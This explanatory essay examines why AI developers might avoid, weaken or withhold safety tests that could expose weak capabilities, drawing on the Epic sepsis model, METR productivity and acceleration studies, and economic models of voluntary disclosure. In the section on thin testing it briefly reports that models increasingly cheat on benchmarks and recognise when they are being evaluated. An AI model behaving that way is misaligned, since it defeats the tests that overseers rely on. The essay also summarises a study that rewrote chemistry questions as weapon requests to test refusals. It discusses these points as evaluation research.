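# Why AI developers avoid safety tests that could expose weak capabilities

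## What a safety test reveals about a product's abilities

AI developers test their systems for safety, and outside researchers test some of them too. They check whether a system fails when someone depends on it, whether it could help a user build a weapon, and whether its safeguards hold. To find out, they have to measure what the system can do, and the result may fall short of what the developer has told customers and investors. A developer that suspects this has a commercial reason to avoid the test, weaken it, keep the result private or stop others from running it. It is hard to establish how often developers act on that reason, because a test that nobody ran leaves little record.

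In one well-documented case, a safety test exposed the weak performance of a hospital program. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, includes a program called the Epic Sepsis Model with its records software. The program scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In June 2021, Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study that tested the program on their own hospital's records, covering 27,697 adult patients and 38,455 hospitalizations in 2018 and 2019.

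The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the program missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. After an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay.

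Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic had counted any case that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had in effect trained the program to predict what clinicians were already noticing. Singh's team used a definition closer to the federal government's and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered its definition of little use to patients. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had picked a low threshold and skipped the tuning each hospital is supposed to do. The company also said the program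 would still likely have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

The Michigan researchers wanted to know whether the program protected patients. They learned how well it worked, which a hospital also wants to know before buying it. The difference between Epic's figures and theirs is a shortfall, the gap between what a seller says a product does and what a test shows it does.

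Epic has since replaced the model. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it began the new version in February 2021, some months before the Michigan paper appeared, and that it had adopted Sepsis-3, the current international consensus definition. Each hospital can now tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. This time the outside result agreed with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. False alarms remain a burden. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 health care organizations were still running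 version 1 in August 2025.

Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, later pooled the outside validations of Epic's tools and got 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of those studies concerned its first-generation models. The newer model's score still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a single locally trained copy of version 2 on 198,494 encounters and scored it against three standard definitions. It scored 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. A vendor that chooses its own definition could therefore influence its score without falsifying anything.

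### What AI safety evaluations measure

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can cause harm, or is likely to. For the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, evaluators mostly measure dangerous abilities, reliability and resistance to misuse. Dangerous abilities include knowledge useful for making a chemical weapon. A reliable system does its job consistently and as its users intend, and a system that resists misuse refuses harmful requests even when someone tries to get around the refusal. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht makes a related distinction between capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do).

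In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should test a model both before and after adding safeguards, and report both results. The first test measures the model's dangerous abilities, to show how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed. The second measures its resistance to misuse with the safeguards in place. To illustrate, they asked four leading models of the time questions from WMDP-Chem, which tests potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge in wording mild enough not to set off safety filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a weapon, GPT-4o complied with half of them and the other three models with fewer than 15%.

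A test of dangerous knowledge also ranks products by how much they know. Gemini's score of 45% would reassure a regulator worried about chemical weapons, but it could also give a company shopping for a chemistry assistant a reason to buy from OpenAI.

The score also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the tester made too little effort. Bowen and colleagues noted that Anthropic had measured dangerous abilities on "low-refusal" versions of its models, since a model that declines to answer doesn't reveal what it knows. A tester who wants to rule out a danger has to try hard, because a determined criminal will. But that effort also brings the score close to the best the product can do, so the developer can't blame a disappointing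 result on the test. Limited elicitation benefits the developer by understating the danger and leaving room to say that the product does better in practice.

Safety tests carry commercial risk when they are informative, meaning that their results could change what a buyer, investor or regulator believes about the product. Rivals also learn from these results. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Self-accelerating AI development is a safety concern, and Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold for it. The threshold is met, roughly, when progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is the plausible cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated METR's overall conclusions about risk freely,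 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential material from speeding up other developers.

Anthropic was also telling investors about the same quantity that week. In its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. The same measurement was therefore relevant to a safety commitment, the value of the shares and what competitors might copy.

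In that case the result made the company look good, which happens often enough that Leicht treats it as a separate problem. He argues that developers benefit from alarming capability results, which they can publicize, because a model that seems able to scheme or break into computers also seems powerful. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a test when they expect an unimpressive result, but can have a reason to run it when they expect a frightening one.

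### A shortfall in AI coding tools, and how it aged

METR had been studying AI's effect on productivity since early 2025, and its first result was that AI fell short of expectations. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers compared completion times, adjusting for the tasks' forecast difficulty.

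The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists whom METR asked predicted 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

That last figure matters most for buyers because it shows that experienced programmers, who had by then spent many hours with the tools, could not tell that AI was slowing them down. If using a tool is this poor a guide to whether it helps, buyers need a controlled test to find out, and most will never run one.

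Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep familiarity with their own code, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI, whose suggestions the programmers accepted less than 44% of the time. They wrote that their results were consistent with AI tools bringing large gains on small new projects or in code that the programmer does not know. They also left open whether better elicitation, such as more computing time or more skilled prompting, would have reversed the result. Earlier researchers had found large gains on easier tasks. In one experiment with GitHub's Copilot, programmers built a very basic web server 56% faster, but Becker and colleagues considered this task untypical of real work and probably similar to material in the models' training data.

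Newer evidence suggests that the slowdown has ended. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and its February 2026 update (METR, 2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI among ten programmers from the first trial and 4% less among 47 new recruits, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered these estimates unreliable because the trial was missing the people and tasks with the most to gain. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and other programmers declined to join. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed. METR had reasons to doubt answers of that size, and its own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains in the value of their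 work than any other group.

By November, at least one METR pilot was comparing two AI models with each other instead of comparing AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of training code run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported from METR's tests of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. A shortfall measured in one generation of models tells us little about the next, so developers can fairly object to old results, but the same objection is also a convenient reason to avoid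 new tests.

### Four choices, and other reasons for thin testing

A developer that expects a shortfall can keep it from view in four ways:

- It can decide not to test. No result then exists for a customer to request or a court to demand, though whether this pays depends on what buyers make of the silence.
- It can choose a weak test, with easy tasks, a convenient definition of success or little elicitation.
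- It can run a good test and withhold the result, or publish only part of it, as when a score that readers expect is missing from a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model.
- It can block outside testers, through licence terms, refusal of access or control over what they publish.

When a model is released without safety results, outsiders often cannot tell whether the developer ran no tests or ran them and did not publish the results.

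A missing or redacted safety test may have a more innocent explanation than weak capabilities. Harder tests can be very expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a tougher cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said he would have to buy the flaws on a market where each can sell for $50,000 to $100,000 and where governments bid against him. Evaluators may also lack time, and some told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Anthropic cited trade secrecy as the reason for its redactions. Some test questions are also too dangerous to publish responsibly, such as those based on unpatched flaws or the steps of making a pathogen.

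Developers may also lack good tests. Models have become too capable for many benchmarks, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. Even METR, which had no product to protect and wanted the answer, could not get a number it trusted from its second trial.

These explanations are sometimes compatible with the commercial one, because the developer often sets the testing conditions and can then cite a time limit it created itself. Chan wrote that evaluators depend on voluntary access and so "have to stay on their good side", and he attributed short testing windows, limited access and costly benchmarks at least partly to that dependence.

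A missing test does not by itself prove a motive, because each of these explanations would account for it. Better evidence would be an internal document stating the reason, or a pattern of the developer paying for expensive tests it expects to do well on while citing cost to skip those it expects to do badly on.

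## When it pays a firm not to test

Whether a firm gains by not testing depends on what buyers conclude when it publishes no result. Economists began to model this around 1980 for ordinary goods, and first concluded that sellers should rarely gain by staying silent. If buyers assume the worst of a silent seller, every seller with a better result than the worst will disclose it. This argument, called unraveling, fails when buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has a bad result or no result, and economists later modeled what firms do in that case.

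### Why silence should give a bad product away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. A seller offers a closed box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. He may leave the box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but he cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to the label. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this, so he writes the true number.

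The same reasoning applies across a whole market, from the best product down. Suppose four sellers have products worth $10, $20, $30 and $40, and buyers cannot tell them apart. If all four stay silent, buyers pay the average, $25. The sellers of the two best products then gain by proving what theirs are worth. Buyers now know that the remaining products are worth $10 or $20 and will pay only $15, so the $20 seller proves his product's value too. The last seller gains nothing by proving his, but buyers can already infer from his silence that it is worth $10.

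Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't falsify it. The buyer treats any missing data as bad news, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few results. The salesman then reports his best few, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported.

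If markets worked this way, a ban on false claims would be enough, and the law wouldn't need to make sellers publish anything. But both models assume that buyers know how much the seller knows. Grossman's buyers know the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom pointed out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A company choosing between two AI systems usually can't verify that a developer has reported everything it knows.

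### Silence that may mean "never tested"

A seller with a bad test result can pretend to have no result. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, calculated how many bad results this would hide. In his model, quality is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and each firm's test has a probability p of being inconclusive. A firm with an inconclusive test labels its product "quality unknown", and a firm with a poor result can use the same label.

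The market settles at a cut-off, with firms above it publishing their results and firms below it saying they don't know. Golding's condition puts the cut-off at √p/(1 + √p), where p is the share of tests that are inconclusive. If a quarter of tests are inconclusive, the cut-off is one-third. Half of all firms then say they don't know, and half of those are hiding a result. If only 1% of tests are inconclusive, the cut-off falls to about 0.09, and nine in ten of the firms that say they don't know are hiding a result. Unraveling returns only when p is zero.

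Golding's buyers are right on average. When p is one-quarter, they value a "quality unknown" product at one-third, the true average for that group. But they overpay for products with hidden bad results and underpay for those that nobody managed to measure.

In that version of the model, firms are uninformed by chance, but a firm can also choose not to learn. Farrell (1985), in *Voluntary disclosure*, made information costly, so that some firms never acquire it. He found that firms might learn less if they had to disclose what they learned, but he did not examine whether mandatory or voluntary disclosure leaves society better off.

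### What a test is worth to the firm

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) compared mandatory disclosure, under which a firm must publish any test results it has, with voluntary disclosure, under which it may withhold them. Neither rule requires the firm to test. Polinsky and Shavell left a separate duty to test out of their model because a regulator who cannot observe each firm's testing costs cannot tell which firms should test.

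Each firm in the model is the only seller of its product and does not initially know how much harm, h, the product does to a buyer. It can pay for a test that reveals h exactly, and it can prove the result to buyers if it chooses. The price of the test varies by firm. Buyers know the general odds of harm but not whether a particular firm has tested. The basic version of the model leaves out legal liability. Polinsky and Shavell wrote about physical risks, but the algebra is the same if h is the value a buyer loses to a shortfall in capability.

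An illustration with invented numbers shows how the model works. Ten million people might buy a product, and the most they would pay for a harmless version ranges evenly from $0 to $10. Production costs nothing. If buyers expect a harm of h dollars and the price is p, then 10 − h − p million of them buy. The firm earns most by charging half of 10 − h, and its profit in millions of dollars is then

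Π(h) = (10 − h)²/4.

The true harm is equally likely to be $0 or $8, so the average is $4. A test costs half the firms $6 million and the other half $14 million.

Take mandatory disclosure first. Buyers know that a firm with a result would have to publish it, so they read silence as honest ignorance and expect the average harm. A silent firm therefore earns Π(4) = $9 million. A firm that tests earns Π(0) = $25 million if the product is harmless and Π(8) = $1 million if it is not, or $13 million on average. The value of the test is the difference:

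E[Π(h)] − Π(E[h]) = 13 − 9 = $4 million,

where E stands for the average. The cheapest test costs $6 million, so nobody tests.

The test is worth something even though the firm can't hide a bad result, because good news raises profit by $16 million and bad news lowers it by only $8 million. After good news the firm sells more units at a higher price, and after bad news it cuts its price to limit the damage. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the value is positive whatever the demand for the product. A firm could always keep its sales constant and change its price by exactly as much as the news changes what buyers will pay, which would leave its average profit unchanged. It can raise its average profit by choosing the best price after each result instead.

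Under voluntary disclosure the firm publishes good news and sits on bad news. Buyers know this, so a silent firm looks worse to them than the average firm. Write E[h|silence] for the harm they expect from it. A test now pays off only when the news is good, and its value is the average over all possible results of

Π(h) − Π(E[h|silence]) when the result is good, and zero when it is bad.

The number of firms that test and buyers' suspicion of silent firms depend on each other. Suppose that firms whose test costs $6 million run it and those whose test costs $14 million do not. A quarter of all firms then find no harm and publish. Another quarter find a harm of $8 and stay silent, as do the half that never tested, whose average harm is $4. The average harm across silent firms is (¼ × 8 + ½ × 4)/¾, or $5.33, and a silent firm earns Π(5.33) = $5.44 million. A test is therefore worth ½ × (25 − 5.44),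 about $9.8 million. Because this is more than $6 million and less than $14 million, only the firms with the $6 million test run it, as supposed, and half of all firms test.

The test is worth $5.8 million more to the firm than under mandatory disclosure. The firm can hide a bad result, which adds $2.2 million on average here. The other $3.6 million arises because buyers suspect firms that say nothing, which makes not testing less profitable. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that firms without liability have more reason to test when they can hide the result. If firms had to compensate buyers for all harm, buyers would not care about the result and the two rules would have the same effect.

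Voluntary disclosure works like this only if buyers cannot find out who has tested. A buyer might ask, and Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that firms would lose the right to keep quiet if the law required a truthful answer to "Did you investigate and get bad news?" A firm that never tested would also like to prove that it hadn't, perhaps by hiring an auditor. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no auditor could establish this, although a government that can take sworn testimony might.

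### More testing can leave people worse off

Polinsky and Shavell measure welfare as the value of the product to its buyers, minus the harm it does them and the costs of production and testing. In the illustration, mandatory disclosure results in higher welfare even though no firm tests.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm buyers expect from a silent firm | $4 | $5.33 |
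| Profit of a silent firm | $9 million | $5.4 million |
| Value of a test to the firm | $4 million | $9.8 million |
| Share of firms that test | none | half |
| Welfare per firm before testing costs | $13.5 million | $15.5 million |
| Average testing cost per firm | $0 | $3 million |
| Welfare per firm | $13.5 million | $12.5 million |

The tests roughly break even. A test costs $6 million, and on average a tested product creates $6.2 million more value than an untested one did under mandatory disclosure. The loss comes from the firms that did not test, because buyers suspect them of hiding something and buy too little from them. This destroys $2.2 million of value per firm.

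The totals also don't show the transfer from customers to the firm. A firm that hides a harm of $8 earns $5.4 million instead of $1 million, while its customers, who pay $2.33 each for the product, lose $3.5 million in total. Someone who cares mainly about protecting buyers would give that loss more weight than Polinsky and Shavell do. Their measure also omits harm to people other than the buyer. If a product endangers strangers, buyers won't pay much less for it, so under either rule the firm gains little by proving it safe.

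A small change in the numbers reverses the ranking of the two rules. If the test cost every firm $5 million, it would still not be worth running under mandatory disclosure, and welfare would stay at $13.5 million. Under voluntary disclosure, every firm would test. Buyers would then infer a harm of $8 from silence, as in the original unraveling argument, and welfare would rise to $14.5 million. Polinsky and Shavell's own two numerical examples differ only in the odds of harm. When harm is probably low, the same firms test under both rules, and mandatory disclosure is better because buyers learn more. Voluntary disclosure is better when harm is probably high, because no firm then tests unless it can keep the result private.

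Stricter enforcement involves the same trade-off. *The enforcement of mandatory disclosure rules* (2018) models a firm that risks a fine if it conceals information, and finds that tougher monitoring reduces selective reporting but also discourages the firm from looking for information. A law that requires an AI developer to publish its test results doesn't cover tests it decided not to run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the value of transparency "is naturally limited by the information these developers have", and therefore treats third-party risk assessment as essential.

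### Models in which firms test too much

Other economists, using similar tools, have concluded that firms test too much. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, assumed that tests are free. In their model, firms test and publish everything, even when the law lets them stay silent. The illustration gives the same result if tests are free. Every firm tests, so buyers know that a silent firm is hiding a harm of $8. If customers know that a test costs an AI developer little compared with what it earns, they should treat a missing result almost as severely as a bad one.

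Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, assumed that testing is costly and still found that voluntary disclosure leads to too much testing and that sellers should have to disclose. This result differs from that of his later work with Polinsky because the seller in the 1994 model captures everything the buyer gains. If the firm in the illustration could charge each customer the most that customer would pay, its profit would double at every level of harm. Under mandatory disclosure, a test would then be worth $8 million to the firm, exactly its value to society, so firms with the $6 million test would run it and the others would rightly not test. Under voluntary disclosure, the test would be worth at least $16 million to the firm. Every firm would test, including those paying $14 million for information worth $8 million to society, and welfare would be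 $16 million per firm instead of $19 million.

An ordinary firm charges everyone the same price, so it captures only part of a test's benefit. When demand is linear, as it is here, Polinsky and Shavell show that under mandatory disclosure the firm gains half of the information's potential value to society. It therefore tests too little, and letting it hide bad results acts as a crude subsidy for testing. Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, likewise finds that voluntary disclosure often leads to too much investigation when the investigating party has all the bargaining power.

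In Golding's model, firms over-test for another reason. Each buyer purchases one unit whatever its quality and, in this part of the paper, doesn't mind risk, so tests change the price of each product but produce no overall gain. Firms still pay for them to avoid being mistaken for worse firms. As more firms test, buyers think worse of those that don't, which gives the rest more reason to test. On Golding's scale, where the gap between the best and worst product is 1, every firm tests if a test costs less than ⅛, and none does if it costs more than ½. Between those costs, either pattern can persist. Secrecy can also lead to extra research. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a result by Henry (2009) in which a researcher working in private may do more research because the audience suspects selective reporting and discounts whatever it sees.

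Golding's conclusion changes when firms can improve their products. Without tests, buyers cannot recognise a better product and won't pay more for it, so firms have no reason to make one. In one of his examples, requiring firms to test leads them all to switch to a better production process and raises welfare by 1/32, but the same requirement lowers welfare by 1/64 if the test costs about a quarter more.

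In safety, the main use of a test is often to find something to fix. Bar-Gill and Porat distinguish between cases where good news is useful, because it shows that an asset is worth investing in, and cases where bad news is useful, because it shows that the asset needs repairs. Their example is a house that may stand over underground water. In their basic model, when bad news is the useful kind, testing under voluntary disclosure is pure waste because sellers never disclose the only results a buyer could act on. They relax this conclusion when sellers can make repairs before the sale, or when buyers can take precautions without knowing for certain. An AI developer that finds a fault before release can usually repair it without telling anyone, so a test may still protect the public even if its result is not published.

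### Sellers who already suspect the answer

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the firm always gains something from a test, so cost is the only reason not to run one. That doesn't explain why a firm would turn down a free test or pay to prevent one. Such a firm must expect the result to become public, since a free test can't hurt a firm that can run it in secret and withhold the result. The result may become public because the law requires publication, an outsider runs the test, or an employee leaks the figures.

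A firm may avoid a test because it already has a good idea of what the test would find. Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms start out knowing no more than their customers, but a company that has built a product and used it for months usually knows more. Bar-Gill and Porat show that the standard results no longer hold when firms have such private knowledge. Under mandatory disclosure, sellers of poor assets skip the investigation so that buyers will confuse them with sellers of good assets who skipped it because it was too expensive.

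Suppose, in the same illustration, that half of the firms are confident and privately put the chance of an $8 harm at one in four, while the other half are suspicious and put it at three in four. Both groups are right on average. Three-quarters of the firms in each group cannot afford a test, and the rest can have one free. Under mandatory disclosure, a suspicious firm expects to earn $7 million if it tests. If it declines, buyers cannot distinguish it from the many firms that could not afford a test, so they expect a harm of about $4.29 and the firm earns $8.2 million. A suspicious firm therefore declines the free test, while a confident firm accepts it.

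A suspicious firm that could easily test gains from staying silent only because testing is too expensive for some honest firms. If the test were free for everyone, only suspicious firms would skip it. Buyers would then expect a harm of $6, a silent firm would earn $4 million, and suspicious firms would do better to test. Similarly, a small AI developer with no evaluation staff may make it easier for a large one to present a missing test as normal.

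### Buyers who believe the marketing

A firm may also refuse a free test because customers already overrate its product. Suppose advertising has persuaded buyers that the harm is only $1, when the average is still $4, and that they do not become suspicious when the firm publishes nothing. The firm now earns (10 − 1)²/4 = $20.25 million by staying silent. If it took the free test and had to disclose the result, it would earn either $25 million or $1 million, still an average of $13 million. It would therefore pay up to $7.25 million to avoid the test.

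Here, good news adds $4.75 million to the firm's profit, while bad news takes away $19.25 million. The firm would lose from the test even with a smaller exaggeration, as long as buyers expect a harm of less than about $2.79. Buyers expect to gain $10.1 million in total but lose an average of $3.4 million.

Exaggerated claims also weaken the reason to test when a firm is free to hide bad news. Such a firm would value the test at only $2.4 million, compared with $9.8 million when buyers are realistic, so it would not pay $6 million for it. A firm can decide against testing without suspecting anything wrong with its product. It only has to notice that its customers expect more than the average result would show.

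Experience ought to correct such beliefs, but perhaps slowly, as METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools suggests. Real markets also contain both credulous and careful buyers. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006) finds that even a small fraction of buyers who always assume high safety raises the profits of safer and less safe firms alike, and weakens the incentive to disclose. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a market in which some buyers worry about a harmful ingredient and others have never heard of it. Advertising a low level of the ingredient reassures the worried buyers but alerts some of the others to the danger, so even good news can hurt the firm that announces it. The more unaware buyers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose, though it discloses more readily when it can aim the message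 at people who already know. An AI developer with a low rate of invented answers could face the same choice if many customers do not realise that AI systems invent answers at all.

These models make a better case for compulsory disclosure than models with rational buyers. Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, observed that mandatory rules were unnecessary in earlier theories, which assumed that every customer understands what a firm discloses. Li and colleagues find that compulsory disclosure helps unaware buyers as long as the firm stays in the market, and that full disclosure gives the firm its strongest reason to reduce the harm. But full disclosure may deter a firm from launching the product, which can leave buyers worse off. In their model, the firm learns its product's quality automatically, so they do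 not consider whether it would avoid finding out.

### Two audiences for one result

Besides informing customers, a test of dangerous abilities may lead a regulator, or the developer's own safety policy, to require costly safeguards if the model is highly capable. Suppose a model is equally likely to be weak, middling or strong, and that proving its level to customers brings in a profit of $10 million, $20 million or $30 million respectively. Proof that the model is strong also triggers safeguards costing $18 million. After safeguards, the developer earns $10 million, $20 million or $12 million, an average of $14 million.

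If the test is inconclusive, customers pay for an average model and the developer earns $20 million. If the regulator acts only on proof of danger, the developer doesn't have to pay for safeguards. It is $6 million better off without a clear answer, because a weak result would reduce its sales and a strong one would require safeguards that cost more than the extra sales bring in.

If the safeguards cost less than $10 million, a strong developer does better by publishing, and unraveling starts again from the top. This fits Leicht's observation that AI developers like to publicise alarming results, as we would expect where alarm helps sales and the required safeguards cost little. The burden of proof also matters. If the regulator required the $18 million of safeguards for every model that had not been shown to be safe without them, a silent developer would earn only $2 million, and all three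 types would rather publish.

Philip Bond and Yao Zeng reach a related conclusion with a different argument in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018). Their firm does not know its audience, which might be an investor who likes high cash flows or a tax authority that will take a share of them. Uncertainty alone does not stop unraveling, because the firm with the best average prospects still discloses first. The firm must also dislike risk. Firms with extreme results then stay silent, since a very high or very low figure would please one audience and put off the other, while firms with middling results disclose. Bond and Zeng cite two studies that fit this pattern, one finding that top business schools are the least likely to publicise their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, and the other that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings tend not to display them.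 Neither proves the theory, since a famous school may stay silent because applicants already know how good it is.

A firm that can't avoid testing may be able to choose a test that reveals little. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) let sellers choose both the test and what to disclose. They predict that most sellers will tend to use pass/fail certificates, which tell a buyer that the product met a standard but not by how much it exceeded it. A planner could improve outcomes by raising that standard. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, more precise evidence costs more, and the seller ends up using whichever form of evidence the market could sustain that is worst for everyone, even as the cost of evidence falls towards zero. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, however, nearly every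 seller takes the test when testing costs vanish. Cheaper evaluations may therefore lead to more testing without making the tests more informative, if developers still decide how precise the tests will be.

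## Whether buyers treat silence as bad news

The argument that a firm can't gain by avoiding a test holds only if buyers notice that a result is missing and think worse of the product because of it. Yet sellers in many markets stay silent, and Dranove and Jin (2010) list the reason for this as the first theoretical question in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of research on product ratings. Experiments and sales records suggest that many buyers are less suspicious of silence than the argument requires.

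### Suspicion in the laboratory and at the cinema

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a game. One player, the sender, sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a second player, the receiver, or says nothing. The sender cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more when the guess is higher.

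If unraveling works, senders with a 4 or 5 show their numbers first, then those with a 3, then those with a 2, and only those with a 1 stay silent.

In the game, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, both in their guesses and in the beliefs they reported, so they were not just being generous to the sender. Nor could they have thought that the sender had nothing to show, because every sender had a number.

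Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Someone who learns the true number after every round can work out what silence usually means. A company that buys an AI system once a year gets far less of this feedback, and METR's 2025 trial showed that even daily users can misjudge whether a tool helps them.

Film studios similarly withhold information from the public when they release a film without first showing it to critics. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue at the US box office. Fans of the withheld films also tended to be disappointed, as we would expect if some of them had not realised that missing reviews were a bad sign. In a follow-up paper, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo noted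 that unreviewed films tend to be below average.

An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, found a 15% gain in the United States but none in foreign markets or DVD sales. This fits the same explanation, since reviews are usually available by the time people buy the DVD. The draft also estimated that moviegoers think one or two steps ahead. In the number game, someone who reasons this far realizes that senders with a 4 or a 5 will speak up, and perhaps that senders with a 3 will follow, but does not conclude that silence means 1.

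Studios withheld only 7% of the films in the draft's sample from critics, which is odd if withholding is so profitable. Brown and his co-authors inferred that studios overestimate how suspicious audiences are, unlike the laboratory senders, who judged their receivers correctly. But studios may also choose carefully which films to withhold. A horror sequel with a loyal following might earn well whatever critics wrote, so its success would be weak evidence of what another film would gain by avoiding them. The published paper concedes that this kind of selection may play a role.

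A cinema ticket is cheap, so few people will spend long wondering why a film has no reviews. A hospital or a bank has more reason to investigate before it buys software. Even so, hundreds of US hospitals installed Epic's sepsis program, and outside researchers later found it was much less accurate than Epic had reported.

### Before and after compulsory labels

When a new law makes every seller disclose, researchers can study how buyers had interpreted silence. In the United States, nutrition labels were voluntary on most foods until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act took effect in 1994. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared supermarket scanner data on salad dressings from before and after the change. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing carried one and most of the higher-fat dressings did not. Unraveling was therefore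 only partial, because the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat and shoppers had no label to tell the moderately fatty from the very fatty.

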